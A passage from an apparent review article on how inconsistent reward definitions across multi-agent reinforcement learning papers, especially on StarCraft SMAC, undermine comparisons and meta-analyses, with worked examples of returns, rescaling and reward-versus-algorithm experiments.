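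The absolute value matters when enemies can regenerate. Suppose an enemy regains 10 shield points during a step in which nobody hits it. $D_t$ is then −10, and the team earns 10 points before scaling. If the agents shoot the shield off again, they earn another 10, for a total of 20 points for no progress. Without the absolute value, the loss and the gain would cancel. *UneVEn* suggests that using the absolute value may harm learning, because agents can earn reward when an enemy's health goes up. Samvelyan and colleagues' written description doesn't mention the absolute value, so someone who rebuilt the reward from it would probably give 10 points per cycle, for the damage alone. *SMAClite* also warns that regeneration can push the return above 20, as happened to IQL on 3s_vs_5z.

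The scaling also gives victory a different weight on each map, because $M$ differs from map to map. A Marine, StarCraft II's basic soldier, has 45 hit points and no shields. On the map 3m, where three Marines fight three others, $M$ is $135 + 30 + 200 = 365$, and the bonus for winning makes up 55% of the maximum return. On 27m_vs_30m, where the agents face 30 Marines, $M$ is $1350 + 300 + 200 = 1850$, and the bonus makes up only 11%. A team that always loses after reducing the last enemy to a single hit point has a win rate of zero on both maps, but its return out of 20 is 8.4 on 3m and 17.7 on 27m_vs_30m.

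The damage points in SMAC's default reward change the task, because a losing team keeps them, which makes some defeats better than others. They resemble potential-based reward shaping, since (apart from the absolute value) they equal the change in a quantity that depends only on the state, the enemies' remaining health. But to leave the best policies unchanged, SMAC would have to subtract these points at the end of every battle.

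Samvelyan and colleagues saw such defeats on a map called *corridor*, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. The best strategy is to move to a narrow passage first, so that the enemies can't surround the team. None of the methods they tested learned this strategy. The agents kept damaging enemies for reward, which the researchers attributed to a lack of exploration.

Besides its default reward, SMAC has a sparse option that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Another option adds penalties when the team's own units are damaged or killed, and many of the contradictions between papers concern these penalties.

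### Does losing a soldier cost anything?

By default it does not. According to *UneVEn*, SMAC has a setting called `reward_only_positive`, which is on unless the user turns it off. While it is on, damage to allied units and their deaths have no effect on the reward. Turning it off makes the reward

$$D_t + 10K_t - p\,(D^{\text{ally}}_t + 10K^{\text{ally}}_t)$$

before scaling and the bonus for winning, where $D^{\text{ally}}_t$ and $K^{\text{ally}}_t$ are the team's own loss of health and its own deaths. The weight $p$ is a separate setting, `reward_negative_scale`. With $p = 0.5$, an allied death costs 5 points, and with $p = 1$ it costs as much as an enemy's death earns. Setting $p$ to zero does not restore the default, because turning the penalties on also removes the absolute value.

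*UneVEn* describes a penalty of $p = 0.5$ for allied deaths as the SMAC default in one appendix, but says in another that the original reward has no such penalty. Both statements can be true if 0.5 is the default size of the penalty but a separate setting keeps penalties off until the user turns them on. A reader who saw only the first statement would conclude that ordinary SMAC results include the penalty.

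*UneVEn* states clearly which reward it used. It calls its tasks the "negative reward version" of SMAC and reports results for penalty weights of 0.5 and 1. The higher weight makes coordination harder to discover, because agents that attack without support lose health and receive the full penalty for it.

*MASER* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is less clear. It introduced the subgoal method that later failed in Molinghen and Lenaerts's laser-beam grid world, and tested it on SMAC with a dense and a sparse reward. The dense reward, which the paper calls "conventional", gives 200 points for a win, 10 for an enemy's death and −5 for an ally's death, plus terms for the health of both sides. According to *UneVEn*, the default includes neither the −5 nor the term for allied health. However, −5 is exactly the value SMAC gives for an ally's death when penalties are turned on and their weight is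 left at 0.5.

The table doesn't establish which reward Jeon and colleagues used in training. They may have trained with penalties on, in which case their dense results are not comparable with those of papers that used the default. Or they may have trained on the default and described it wrongly, in which case their results are unaffected, but anyone who rebuilds the reward from the table will create a different task.

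The table is also ambiguous about health, because it lists the dense reward for an enemy's health as minus its *remaining* health. Taken literally, this would subtract 135 points from the team's reward at every step until it began to damage three unhurt Marines, giving agents a strong incentive to finish quickly. The health term in SMAC's default reward counts only changes in health. The table entry is probably shorthand for that change, but readers would need to know the code to recognize this.

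Two later papers print nearly the same table. One, *FoX* (2023), on exploration through team formations, describes the original SMAC reward as covering damage "dealt or taken". The other, *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), says its dense reward matches the standard one in PyMARL, the training code that Samvelyan and colleagues released with SMAC. *UneVEn*, whose experiments also used PyMARL, instead describes a default reward that leaves out allied losses.

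Other descriptions of SMAC's dense reward are also inconsistent. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) includes damage received. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula with only damage dealt, kills and victory, and *SMAClite* doesn't mention allied losses either. Including allied losses is an easy mistake to make, because SMAC can subtract them and general accounts of its shaped reward tend to list the penalties alongside the bonuses.

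### What "sparse" means

Jeon and colleagues made their sparse reward by removing the health terms from their dense one. The sparse reward gives 200 points for a win, 10 for each enemy killed and −5 for each ally killed. *FoX* lists the same values, as do Wu and colleagues. *LAGMA* (2024), a method that guides agents towards promising states, also follows Jeon and colleagues in its sparse-reward tests.

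For its dense tests, however, *LAGMA* uses Samvelyan and colleagues' default reward. If that default ignores allied losses, switching from LAGMA's dense reward to its sparse one removes the points for damage and adds a penalty for allied deaths. In Jeon and colleagues' table, both rewards include the penalty for allied deaths, so only the health terms change. Two papers can therefore use the same sparse reward and still make different comparisons between dense and sparse rewards.

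*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* uses a stricter reward, which is 1 when all enemies are dead and 0 otherwise. The paper notes the difference and calls the earlier kind "semi-sparse". Other researchers also reward only victory, but give 100 points for it. SMAC's built-in sparse option differs from both because it subtracts a point for losing.

How much the semi-sparse reward helps depends on the map. On 3m, the agents earn 10 points for their first kill, so they can learn that killing is good long before they win a battle. With a win-only reward, they receive nothing until they have killed all three enemies. On 2m_vs_1z, two Marines fight a single Zealot, so the first kill is also the win. The team gets both bonuses at once, and the semi-sparse reward becomes a win-only reward with a penalty for losing Marines. Jeon et al. and *FoX* both use these two maps, so each paper's "sparse" results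 cover tasks with intermediate rewards for kills and one without.

Differences in reward limit how far a result generalises. Jeon and colleagues report that QMIX can learn 3m under their sparse reward, but this does not show that it could learn the map if it were rewarded only for winning.

The size of the win bonus also matters, because many methods designed for sparse rewards add a reward of their own to keep agents exploring. MASER, for example, adds a penalty of 0.03 times the average distance between the agents and their current subgoals. If a win is worth 1 point instead of 200, this penalty counts for 200 times as much relative to winning. A method tuned for one size of win-only reward may therefore behave very differently under another, even though the two rewards alone rank all policies in the same order.

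Even the listed rewards may not be the ones the learner receives. Jeon and colleagues don't say in their table whether they used SMAC's reward scaling. If they left it on, the 200 points for winning on 3m became 11, and the MASER penalty was 18 times as large relative to the reward for winning as it would be without scaling.

*Wonder Wins Ways* (2025), which tests a curiosity-based exploration method on a sparse version of SMACv2, does not give exact reward values. Agents receive a large reward for a win, zero or less for a loss, and zero or slightly less for a draw. Many different reward functions fit that description, and they can encourage different behavior. For example, if the reward is −1 for a loss and −0.1 for a draw, and running out of time counts as a draw, agents that expect to lose would do better to prolong the battle until time runs out. This would increase their return but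 not their win rate, because SMAC's evaluation rules count running out of time as a defeat. If the reward is zero for both losses and draws, agents have no reason to do this.

Kapoor and colleagues use "sparse" in another sense, for a reward that covers the same events as a dense reward but arrives only at the end of the episode. They train on 5m_vs_6m in *SMAClite*, where five Marines face six. Each agent earns points for the damage it deals and 10 for each enemy it kills. If the team wins, each surviving agent also receives 40, which is 200 divided by the number of agents. Kapoor and colleagues scale the returns so that the team can earn at most 20. A team that loses still receives reward for the damage it dealt and the enemies it killed.

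Their way of dividing the bonus also rewards survival without an explicit penalty for deaths. In a win, the team collects the full 200 points if all five Marines survive and 80 if two survive. Each death in a winning battle therefore reduces the team's reward by 40 points, eight times Jeon and colleagues' penalty, while a death in a losing battle carries no penalty. This gives an individual Marine a reason to stay at the back and let others take the damage.

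### Other libraries and other benchmarks

Reimplementing a benchmark can also change its reward. SMAX's default reward is based on damage as a fraction of the enemies' health, plus a bonus for the final result, with no separate bonus for kills. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* compares this default with two variants. One gives no reward until the battle ends. The other replaces the damage reward with a bonus for each enemy death, equal to the bonus for winning divided by the number of enemies.

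The paper likens this bonus to the one for kills in SMAC, but its weight relative to winning is very different. In SMAX, all the kills together are always worth as much as the win, so each kill is worth a third of a win with three enemies and less on larger maps. In SMAC's default reward and in Jeon and colleagues' sparse reward, a kill is worth a twentieth of a win. SMAC gives 10 points per kill on every map, so killing 30 enemies earns 300 points, more than the 200 for winning.

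Software can also change the reward without replacing the simulator. DI-engine's *SMAC*, a documentation page for a general reinforcement learning library, describes the original environment as giving a reward of 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. To make training easier, the library adds what the page calls a "fake reward". It is the health the enemies have lost minus the health the team has lost, plus 20 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. A kill is worth twice as much as in SMAC's default, and damage to the team lowers the reward.

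The page's example configuration, however, turns on `reward_only_positive`, which removes allied losses from the reward in SMAC. Unless the setting means something else in DI-engine, the example doesn't produce the reward that the page describes. If a paper reported only training on SMAC with DI-engine, readers couldn't tell which of the two rewards it used. The page also defines an episode's return as the sum of the fake reward, so a return from DI-engine may not be comparable with one from SMAC's own code.

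Similar problems arise outside StarCraft, where there is less documentation. In Level-Based Foraging, Wu and colleagues say that agents receive the level of the food they collect divided by their own level. If agents of levels 1 and 2 together collect a level 2 item, the weaker agent gets 2 points and the stronger one gets 1, a total of 3 for a single item. On several tasks in the same benchmark, the best return that Papoudakis and colleagues report for a whole episode is 1.00. Wu and colleagues may have worded their description loosely, but a reader who followed it would build a reward that favours weaker agents and has a different scale.

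Even a single study can use two different rewards for the warehouse tasks. Christianos and colleagues, for example, summed the robots' rewards for QMIX, so with two robots, a delivery gives both a point, including the robot that did nothing.

*Wonder Wins Ways* also changes the rewards of VMAS, a collection of simulated physical tasks for several agents. In one task, the agents have to carry an object to a goal. The paper removes the intermediate rewards and gives a large one on arrival, with "zero or minimal rewards during transit". The difference between zero and minimal matters here because even a small reward, if it grows as the object approaches the goal, guides the agents towards it, which a reward of zero does not.

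### Two battles scored under each rule

Two imaginary battles on 3m show how much these definitions can differ. In the first, the team kills all three enemies and loses one Marine, while the other two finish unhurt. In the second, the team deals 130 points of damage, killing two enemies and leaving the third with 5 hit points, before losing all three Marines. The table gives each battle's total reward before scaling and without discounting.

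The last column shows how much each rule encourages a team to take risks. Suppose the team can either accept the narrow defeat for certain or try an attack. If the attack works, the team wins exactly as in the first battle, and if it fails, all three Marines die without hurting anyone. The break-even chance is the probability of success at which both choices have the same expected return.

| Reward rule | Win, one Marine lost | Narrow defeat | Break-even chance |
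|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC default: damage dealt, 10 per kill, 200 for a win | 365 | 150 | 41% |
| Default plus penalties for allied losses, weight 0.5 | 337.5 | 67.5 | 36% |
| Default plus penalties for allied losses, weight 1 | 310 | −15 | 32% |
| Damage dealt minus damage taken, 20 per kill, 200 for a win | 350 | 35 | 35% |
| Damage dealt, 10 per kill, 200 for a win split equally but paid only to survivors | 298 | 150 | 50% |
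| Semi-sparse: 10 per kill, −5 per allied death, 200 for a win | 225 | 5 | 8% |
| Win-only: 1 for a win | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| SMAC's sparse option: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 1 | −1 | 0% |

After scaling, SMAC's default rule gives the win a return of 20 and the narrow defeat a return of 8.2, or 41% as much. The defeat's return is 2% of the win's under the semi-sparse rule, zero under the win-only rule, and negative if allied and enemy losses have equal weight.

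A team that maximised the default reward would choose certain defeat over a 40% chance of winning. Under the semi-sparse reward, the same team would attack if its chance of success were above 8%, and under either of the last two rules it would attack if it had any chance of success. Penalties for allied losses make the team more willing to attack in this example because the Marines all die in the narrow defeat too, so the cautious option doesn't save any of them.

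These differences may not show up in published win rates on 3m. QMIX reached a median win rate of 100% on this map in the original release of SMAC, and a team that can win nearly every time has no reason to settle for a narrow defeat under any of these rules. On such a map, the choice of reward mainly affects how quickly agents learn to win. On maps where victories are rare, it can also affect whether trying to win earns the most reward. In the most extreme case, a defeat on 27m_vs_30m leaves one enemy with a single hit point and earns 1,639 of the 1,850 points available under the default reward. A team that could be sure of this result would earn more on average by taking it than by attempting a strategy that won 88% of the time and otherwise earned nothing.

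## What surveys and meta-analyses of published results show

Reviews of the literature have found that published scores for the same algorithm on the same map differ, often by a lot. Such differences may well arise if laboratories train on different rewards under one benchmark name. But the two main reviews did not record which reward each paper used, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from rewards.

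### One algorithm, many scores

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub et al., 2022) reports the first large audit of how researchers evaluate cooperative MARL. It covers 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and records the algorithms, environments, versions, metrics and evaluation procedures in each. QMIX was the most popular algorithm, used in 35 papers, and SMAC was the most popular benchmark, used in 37.

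On several SMAC maps, the scores that papers reported for QMIX varied widely. Gorsane and colleagues looked more closely at one map, MMM2. Differences in environment version and training length explained some of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on both and on every implementation and evaluation detail they reported. Gorsane and colleagues attributed part of the remaining disagreement to details that papers left out. A reward setting could be one of these, but they don't discuss that possibility or include the reward in their list of recorded items.

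About 81% of the SMAC results in their data are win rates, which don't depend on the units of the reward. Differences in those units therefore can't directly produce most of the spread, though they could if the results were returns. A different reward could affect win rates only through training, by making agents learn to win more or less often.

The papers also left out much of what a reader would need to find the cause of the disagreements. Of the 75, 53 gave the number of independent training runs, 36 released their code, 20 said how often they tested the agents during training, and one used a statistical test. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers from April to December 2022 and found that QMIX's scores still varied widely, except on easy maps such as 8m.

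Papers can also use the same name for different versions of an environment. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) examined five papers on offline learning, in which agents learn from recorded games instead of playing. No SMAC map appeared in all five papers. Two of them supplied recordings for the map 5m_vs_6m, but the recordings were incompatible because one paper had used a modified version of SMAC.

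### Choosing the maps

Researchers can also change the result of a comparison by choosing which maps to include. Samvelyan and colleagues had published the raw data behind their original SMAC results, with five runs each of four algorithms on 14 maps. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed these data and confirmed that QMIX was the best of the four. When they kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, QMIX no longer beat VDN, and VDN learned faster.

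They picked the six maps to demonstrate the danger of selective reporting, so the exercise doesn't show that anyone has cheated. But researchers do have many maps to choose from. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, and the papers in the audit used 39 SMAC maps in total, half of which appeared in only one or two papers.

All the runs in this example used the same benchmark release and reward rule, so a rule change can't explain why QMIX's lead disappeared. The cause must be a difference between the maps, although one such difference is the weight of the bonus for winning, which SMAC's scaling changes from map to map.

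The choice of benchmark can have a similar effect. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* warns that researchers have concentrated on a few benchmarks such as SMAC, and reports that leading methods can fall behind standard baselines on a wider range of cooperative tasks. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends looking at results game by game instead of relying on averages. Readers also need results for each task to see whether an algorithm's advantage depends on the kind of reward.

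### The protocol and its normalised returns

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol. Algorithms that reuse old experience, such as QMIX, train for 2 million steps, and those that need fresh experience, such as PPO, train for 20 million. Each algorithm gets ten independent training runs, with 32 test episodes every 10,000 steps. Under the protocol, researchers always report both the return and the environment's own metric, such as win rate, and publish their settings, code and raw data.

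Win rates stay comparable when rewards differ, but the protocol combines tasks using returns, which it rescales so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, much as Papoudakis and colleagues did. This rescaling cancels a change of reward only if the change multiplies all returns by the same positive number or adds the same constant to them. Most differences between SMAC rewards are not of this kind.

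Take three imaginary teams on 3m, whose behaviour is fixed. Team A wins 40% of its battles, losing one Marine each time, and otherwise dies without hurting anyone. Team B always loses narrowly, killing two enemies and leaving the third with 5 hit points. Team C always dies without hurting anyone. Under three of the rewards that papers have used on SMAC, their rescaled returns are:

| Reward rule | Team A | Team B | Team C |
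|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC default | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Semi-sparse: 10 per kill, −5 per allied death, 200 for a win | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Win-only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the same behavior, Team B ranks first under the default reward and ties for last under the win-only reward. The numbers aren't comparable across papers, although they look comparable because they all lie between 0 and 1.

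The protocol's template for reporting experiments has a row for whether the learner normalises rewards and space for environment settings, but no row for the reward function. Gorsane and colleagues demonstrate the template on Flatland, a benchmark in which trains have to reach their destinations. Each train loses points until it arrives, and all trains gain points once they have all arrived. Two adjustable weights set the balance between these terms. The completed template gives the size of the grid and the number of trains, but neither weight.

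In the same demonstration, QMIX's rescaled return is 0.59, but its completion rate is 0.16, meaning that about one train in six arrived. Someone who saw only the return might think QMIX had done fairly well. Both figures have wide confidence intervals.

### Measuring the disagreement

In October 2025, Li and Liu published the first quantitative meta-analysis of cooperative MARL, *Quantifying Statistical Heterogeneity and Reproducibility in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They screened 324 studies of SMAC and included 22, two of which seem to be versions of the same paper on a method called RMIX. They covered five algorithms on five maps, for a total of 25 combinations, or cells. The algorithms were IQL, VDN, QMIX, COMA (which estimates how much each agent's action contributed) and QTRAN (a relative of QMIX that can represent more kinds of team value). For each cell, they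 read the win rate after 2 million training steps off the published graphs.

Training runs involve chance, so two laboratories with identical methods would still get slightly different averages. Suppose instead that each laboratory could repeat its experiment forever. Each would end up with a true average win rate, and the variance of those true averages is the *between-study variance*, $\tau^2$. If it is zero, the laboratories differ only by luck. I-squared compares it with the variance due to luck within studies, $\bar v$:

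$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \bar v}.$$

Li and Liu found an I-squared of at least 80% in 17 of the 25 cells. This means that real differences between studies account for at least four fifths of the total variation in those cells.

Li and Liu seem to have understated I-squared. They used the squared standard deviation across training runs as the variance due to luck, but the variance of an average over $n$ runs is smaller by a factor of $n$. With five runs per study and the same $\tau^2$, a reported 80% would become 95%. But as Li and Liu point out, I-squared is a ratio, so it can be high even when all the differences are tiny. IQL on MMM2 has an I-squared of 93%, although its average win rate is below 1%.

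A *prediction interval* shows more clearly what the disagreement means in practice. It is the range in which the true average of a new study should fall, usually with 95% probability. Suppose the average over many studies is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points, and the studies' true averages have a standard deviation of 20 points. The confidence interval for the overall average is then about 72% to 88%. The prediction interval is $80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{4^2 + 20^2}$, or about 40% to 120%, which in practice means anything above 40%.

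The intervals in the meta-analysis are often this wide, and some extend past 0% or 100%. On the 1c3s5z map, which researchers consider easy, QMIX, VDN and QTRAN average 88% to 89%, but their prediction intervals reach below 50%. A result of 50% for QMIX on this map would therefore not necessarily be a mistake.

The best-known ranking of the algorithms also appears to change on one map, 2c_vs_64zg, where two agents fight 64 enemies. In the original SMAC results, QMIX won 46% of its games, VDN 16% and IQL 3%. The pooled averages are 11% for QMIX, 6% for VDN and 14% for IQL, which Li and Liu describe as a reversal. However, the standard errors are 26 points for QMIX and 10 for IQL, so the pooled data don't show which of the two is better on this map.

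### What explained the spread, and what nobody tested

Li and Liu then tested whether three properties of the studies, called moderators, could explain why results differed between studies. These were the year of publication, the version of StarCraft II, and a score from 0 to 4 for how completely a paper reported its methods.

Of the three moderators, only the year explained a significant amount of the variation between studies (p = 0.024). Including it reduced the estimated standard deviation between studies from 8.3 to 7.6 percentage points. This is fairly weak evidence, because a standard correction for three separate tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, and a model with all three moderators did not fit significantly better than one with none (p = 0.18). The year is also only a proxy for whatever changed over time, such as software, default settings or tuning habits.

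Neither the game version nor completeness of reporting had a detectable effect (both p = 0.57). But the model included only effects that raise or lower all of a study's win rates together, so it could miss a new game version that helped QMIX and hurt VDN by the same amount.

Li and Liu did not include the reward specification among their moderators. They did require every included study to use unmodified SMAC code, which should exclude papers that rewrote the reward. The studies could still have used different rewards, because researchers can switch on SMAC's sparse reward or its penalties for allied losses without modifying the code.

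It seems more likely that all 22 studies used the default reward than that a few used different settings, because they were comparing standard algorithms on a standard benchmark, but the meta-analysis can't confirm this. If they all used the default, other causes produced the whole spread in results, and the data can't show what a different reward would do. If a few used different settings, those may have contributed to the spread. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in psychology, where a set of coordinated infant studies held most features of the experiment constant, which made it hard to tell which features mattered.

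### Other explanations

Many other factors could also explain differences between published scores. Gorsane and colleagues emphasise implementation, noting that the choice of optimiser, the exploration schedule and even the number of simulations running in parallel can change an algorithm's score considerably. Papers also sometimes use the same name for different algorithms. Formanek and colleagues found that the five papers they examined all claimed to beat "multi-agent CQL" but did not all mean the same method. When they tested two plausible versions, one did better on 8m and the other on 5m_vs_6m.

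Tuning may matter as much. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) substantially improved cooperation in every algorithm they tested by adjusting hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) alone. Researchers who tune their baselines carefully will therefore report higher scores for them than those who don't.

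The random seed, which determines the chance events in a training run, is another source of disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that, on one set of Atari games, comparing algorithms with five runs per task shows a false improvement more than half the time. Five is also the most common number of runs in SMAC papers. But seeds are a poor explanation for a high I-squared, because I-squared already allows for chance variation. That allowance depends on each paper's estimate of its own variability, which is rough when it comes from only five runs.

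The game version may still affect reported performance, despite the null result. The notes published with the SMAC code warn that performance is not always comparable between versions and that the original results came from version 4.6.2, not 4.10. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a third version, 4.1.2, and gives a similar warning.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) documents five kinds of defect in the code of a five-agent benchmark, some of them in the reward function. An auditor might file a defect in the reward function under "implementation", even though it trains agents on a different reward.

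### What a test of the reward would need

To test reward as a moderator, an audit would first have to record the reward used for every score. The formula printed in a paper may not be enough to identify it. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for SMAC with the weights for kills and wins, which is more than many papers do, but it omits the absolute value that *UneVEn* found in the code. The full settings file and code version would show which reward was used.

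The record also has to cover each algorithm separately, because a single entry for "the benchmark's reward" would hide differences between them. For example, *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a new competitive benchmark, publishes a table of its rewards, including a 0.05-point penalty for each teammate's death, and states that its PPO-based learners receive partly individual rewards. QMIX multiplies the whole reward by its own scaling factor before learning.

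Next, the rewards would have to vary, and not in step with something else. If every study with a sparse reward also used the same software library, no analysis could separate the two. The audit would need a fair number of studies as well. Imagine that 18 of 22 studies used the default reward and four used another. With a standard deviation of 8.3 points between studies, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of

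$$8.3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18} + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points},$$

even with no noise from training runs. Only a difference of nearly 10 points would be statistically significant.

Finally, the analysis would have to test whether the reward changes the gap between algorithms. A reward that raises every win rate by 10 points makes scores incomparable between papers but doesn't change the ranking. A simple check is to count how often QMIX beats IQL under each reward. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) used a similar count on 126 configurations of software-writing agents to see whether the same behaviour was associated with success in some configurations and failure in others.

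No audit published by early December 2026 appears to have done this for MARL. Tessera et al. (2026) audited popular benchmarks, but asked whether the tasks require agents to remember and coordinate. Outside MARL, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked what 42 papers on training language models reported, and did not rank the methods because their data, budgets and rules for judging success differed too much. *Rollout Cards* (2026) found 37 discrepancies in reporting rules across 50 software repositories for AI agents, and showed that rescoring saved records under different rules could change which model ranked first.

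Saved records would help in MARL too, since anyone could use them to recompute the returns of old SMAC battles under a new reward. But finding out how the agents would have played had they trained on that reward requires new training runs. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) reports such runs, and the leading algorithm changed with the reward in the same environment.

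## Experiments that change the reward and keep the environment fixed

To test whether an algorithm's advantage depends on the reward, researchers need to train at least two algorithms on at least two rewards in one environment and see whether the gap in win rate changes. Few studies do this. *Coopetition-Gym v1* is an exception, and its leading algorithm changed with the reward. Most experiments on rewards train a single algorithm, so they show how much the reward affects that algorithm but not whether another algorithm would have gained or lost as much.

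### Rewards and goals in Connector and SMAX

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, which proposes a method that learns without a reward, reports one of the most recent tests. The multi-agent version, ICPPO, receives a description of a goal, such as an enemy team with no health left, and learns to estimate which actions make that goal more likely. The paper reports a test of whether goals are easier to specify well than rewards, which compares how much IPPO's win rate varies when it is trained on different rewards with how much ICPPO's varies when it is trained on different goals.

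The two test environments are a ten-unit SMAX battle and Connector, a puzzle in which ten agents on a 10×10 grid each draw a path from a starting square to a target. Paths may not overlap, and the team wins when every agent has connected. The paper's standard is ten training runs of 80 million steps each.

The four Connector rewards are as follows. In each case the program adds up the agents' individual rewards and gives every agent the total.

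| Reward | What each agent adds to the total |
|---|---|
| Dense (default) | 1 for connecting, −0.03 for every step spent unconnected |
| Negative distance | minus its distance from its target, at every step |
| On connection | 1 for connecting |
| Sparse | 1, but only when all ten agents are connected |

On SMAX, the paper compares the default damage-based reward with one that pays for kills and one that pays only for the final result.

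In both environments, IPPO's win rate varied far more across rewards than ICPPO's did across goals. The paper concludes that the choice of goal affects performance much less than the choice of reward, and that small changes to a reward can cause large drops in performance.

This experiment tests only one algorithm with each reward, so it compares scores across rewards and does not rank algorithms. But ICPPO does not train on the reward, so its score is a fixed reference point. On this Connector task, ICPPO reached a win rate of 46.2%, and IPPO reached 39.3% with the default reward. A reward that raised IPPO's win rate by more than seven points would reverse the ranking, and a worse reward would widen ICPPO's lead. On SMAX, the two methods roughly tie under the default reward, so a reward that hurt IPPO badly would give ICPPO a clear win. The paper's finding that rewards are fragile therefore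 applies to its main comparison, which gives IPPO one reward per environment.

The contrast between goals and rewards may be smaller than it looks, because the coarsest goal contains more information than the coarsest reward. One Connector goal is the fraction of agents that have connected, so a team with nine connections is closer to the goal than a team with three, but under the sparse reward both count as complete failures. The fair comparison for that goal is the "on connection" reward, which also gives credit for each agent. SMAX has the same mismatch, since all three of its goals reflect partial progress against the enemy and the sparse reward does not.

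The four Connector rewards also differ in more than density. Suppose that nine agents connect at step 50 and the tenth never does, and that the episode runs for its full 100 steps. Without discounting, the dense reward gives the team

$$9 - 0.03\,(9 \times 49 + 100) = -7.2 .$$

If all ten agents instead connect at step 80, the team earns $10 - 0.03 \times 10 \times 79 = -13.7$. The dense reward therefore favours the quick failure over the slow win. The "on connection" reward gives 9 for the failure and 10 for the win, and the sparse reward gives 0 and 10. Agents may face this choice because a short path can block a teammate. A low win rate under one of these rewards could mean that IPPO learned badly, or that it learned well but the reward favoured something other than winning.

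Some reward changes don't affect results. The same paper tests ordinary PPO on Navix, a set of single-agent mazes where reaching the goal earns 1 point. Adding penalties of 0.01 for each step and each collision with a wall made no difference to final performance.

### Individual and shared rewards

A designer can also keep the rewarded events the same and change who receives the reward. Li and Li (2026), in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, do this for simulated drones that inspect points on a grid. Each inspection takes one to five time steps, and several drones can work on it at once. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every inspection and keep enough charge to fly home. Each drone learns with its own deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network.

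With individual rewards, each drone is rewarded for the progress its own action makes on the inspections, plus a bonus for remaining battery charge when the mission succeeds. The shared reward depends on what all the drones do.

On a 5×5 grid with two to ten drones, individual and shared rewards led to similar success rates, although drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps. Li and Li then enlarged the grid to 8×8. The success rate stayed close to 100% with individual rewards, but with the shared reward it fell drastically and training stopped converging. They don't report how many training runs each result is based on.

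Li and Li explain the collapse by credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent deserves credit for a shared reward. That is plausible, but the larger grids also had more drones and longer flights. Li and Li raised the number of drones from 10 to 15, 20 and finally 26 to keep the density of inspections at about 40%. DQN could handle the largest grid with individual rewards, so distance alone does not explain the failure, though it could still make a shared reward harder to learn from. A run with ten drones on the 8×8 grid would help to separate the two factors, although it would also lower the density of inspections.

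In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) found the opposite result with a much smaller team of players, using a two-player version of the Atari game Space Invaders. By default, each player earns points for the aliens it shoots and a bonus when its partner gets hit. Lee and colleagues removed the bonus and compared the remaining individual rewards with a team reward equal to their sum. They trained each algorithm five times per reward with default settings.

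The team reward had little effect on MAPPO, on a version of MAPPO with memory, or on independent learners. Plain MAPPO scored far higher than the version with memory under the team reward, and the changes in their scores were too small to have altered that ranking. Lee and colleagues suggest that MAPPO is robust to the change because its critic learns from the actions of both players. They limit their conclusion about independent learners to games with a few agents that see everything and have the same task.

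A simple calculation shows why the number of agents could matter so much. Suppose that each of $K$ agents contributes a random amount to the team reward at every step, independently of the others and with variance $\sigma^2$. An agent with an individual reward has to detect the effect of its own actions against noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With the team reward, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} r^j\Big) = K\sigma^2 ,$$

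so the agent needs about $K$ times as much experience to measure the same effect equally well. In Space Invaders that means twice as much, which a long training run can absorb. With 26 drones it means 26 times as much. Real teammates are not independent, and a critic that sees everyone's actions can remove part of the noise, which is one reason to expect MAPPO to suffer less than DQN. If so, replacing individual rewards with a shared one would change the ranking of the two algorithms in a large team but not in a pair. Neither study tests this, because Li and Li used only DQN and Lee and colleagues only two players.

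### Outcome rewards for language-model agents

Researchers now also use MARL to train teams of language models. *STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of agents built on Qwen3, an open-weight language model. For puzzles, one agent writes code to find a solution, and the other checks the output and decides on the final moves.

The AT-GRPO algorithm adapts GRPO, which samples several answers, compares their rewards and makes the above-average ones more likely. In a team, answers from later turns follow different conversations, so comparing them is unfair. AT-GRPO instead samples four answers from the same agent at the same point in the same conversation, and compares only those.

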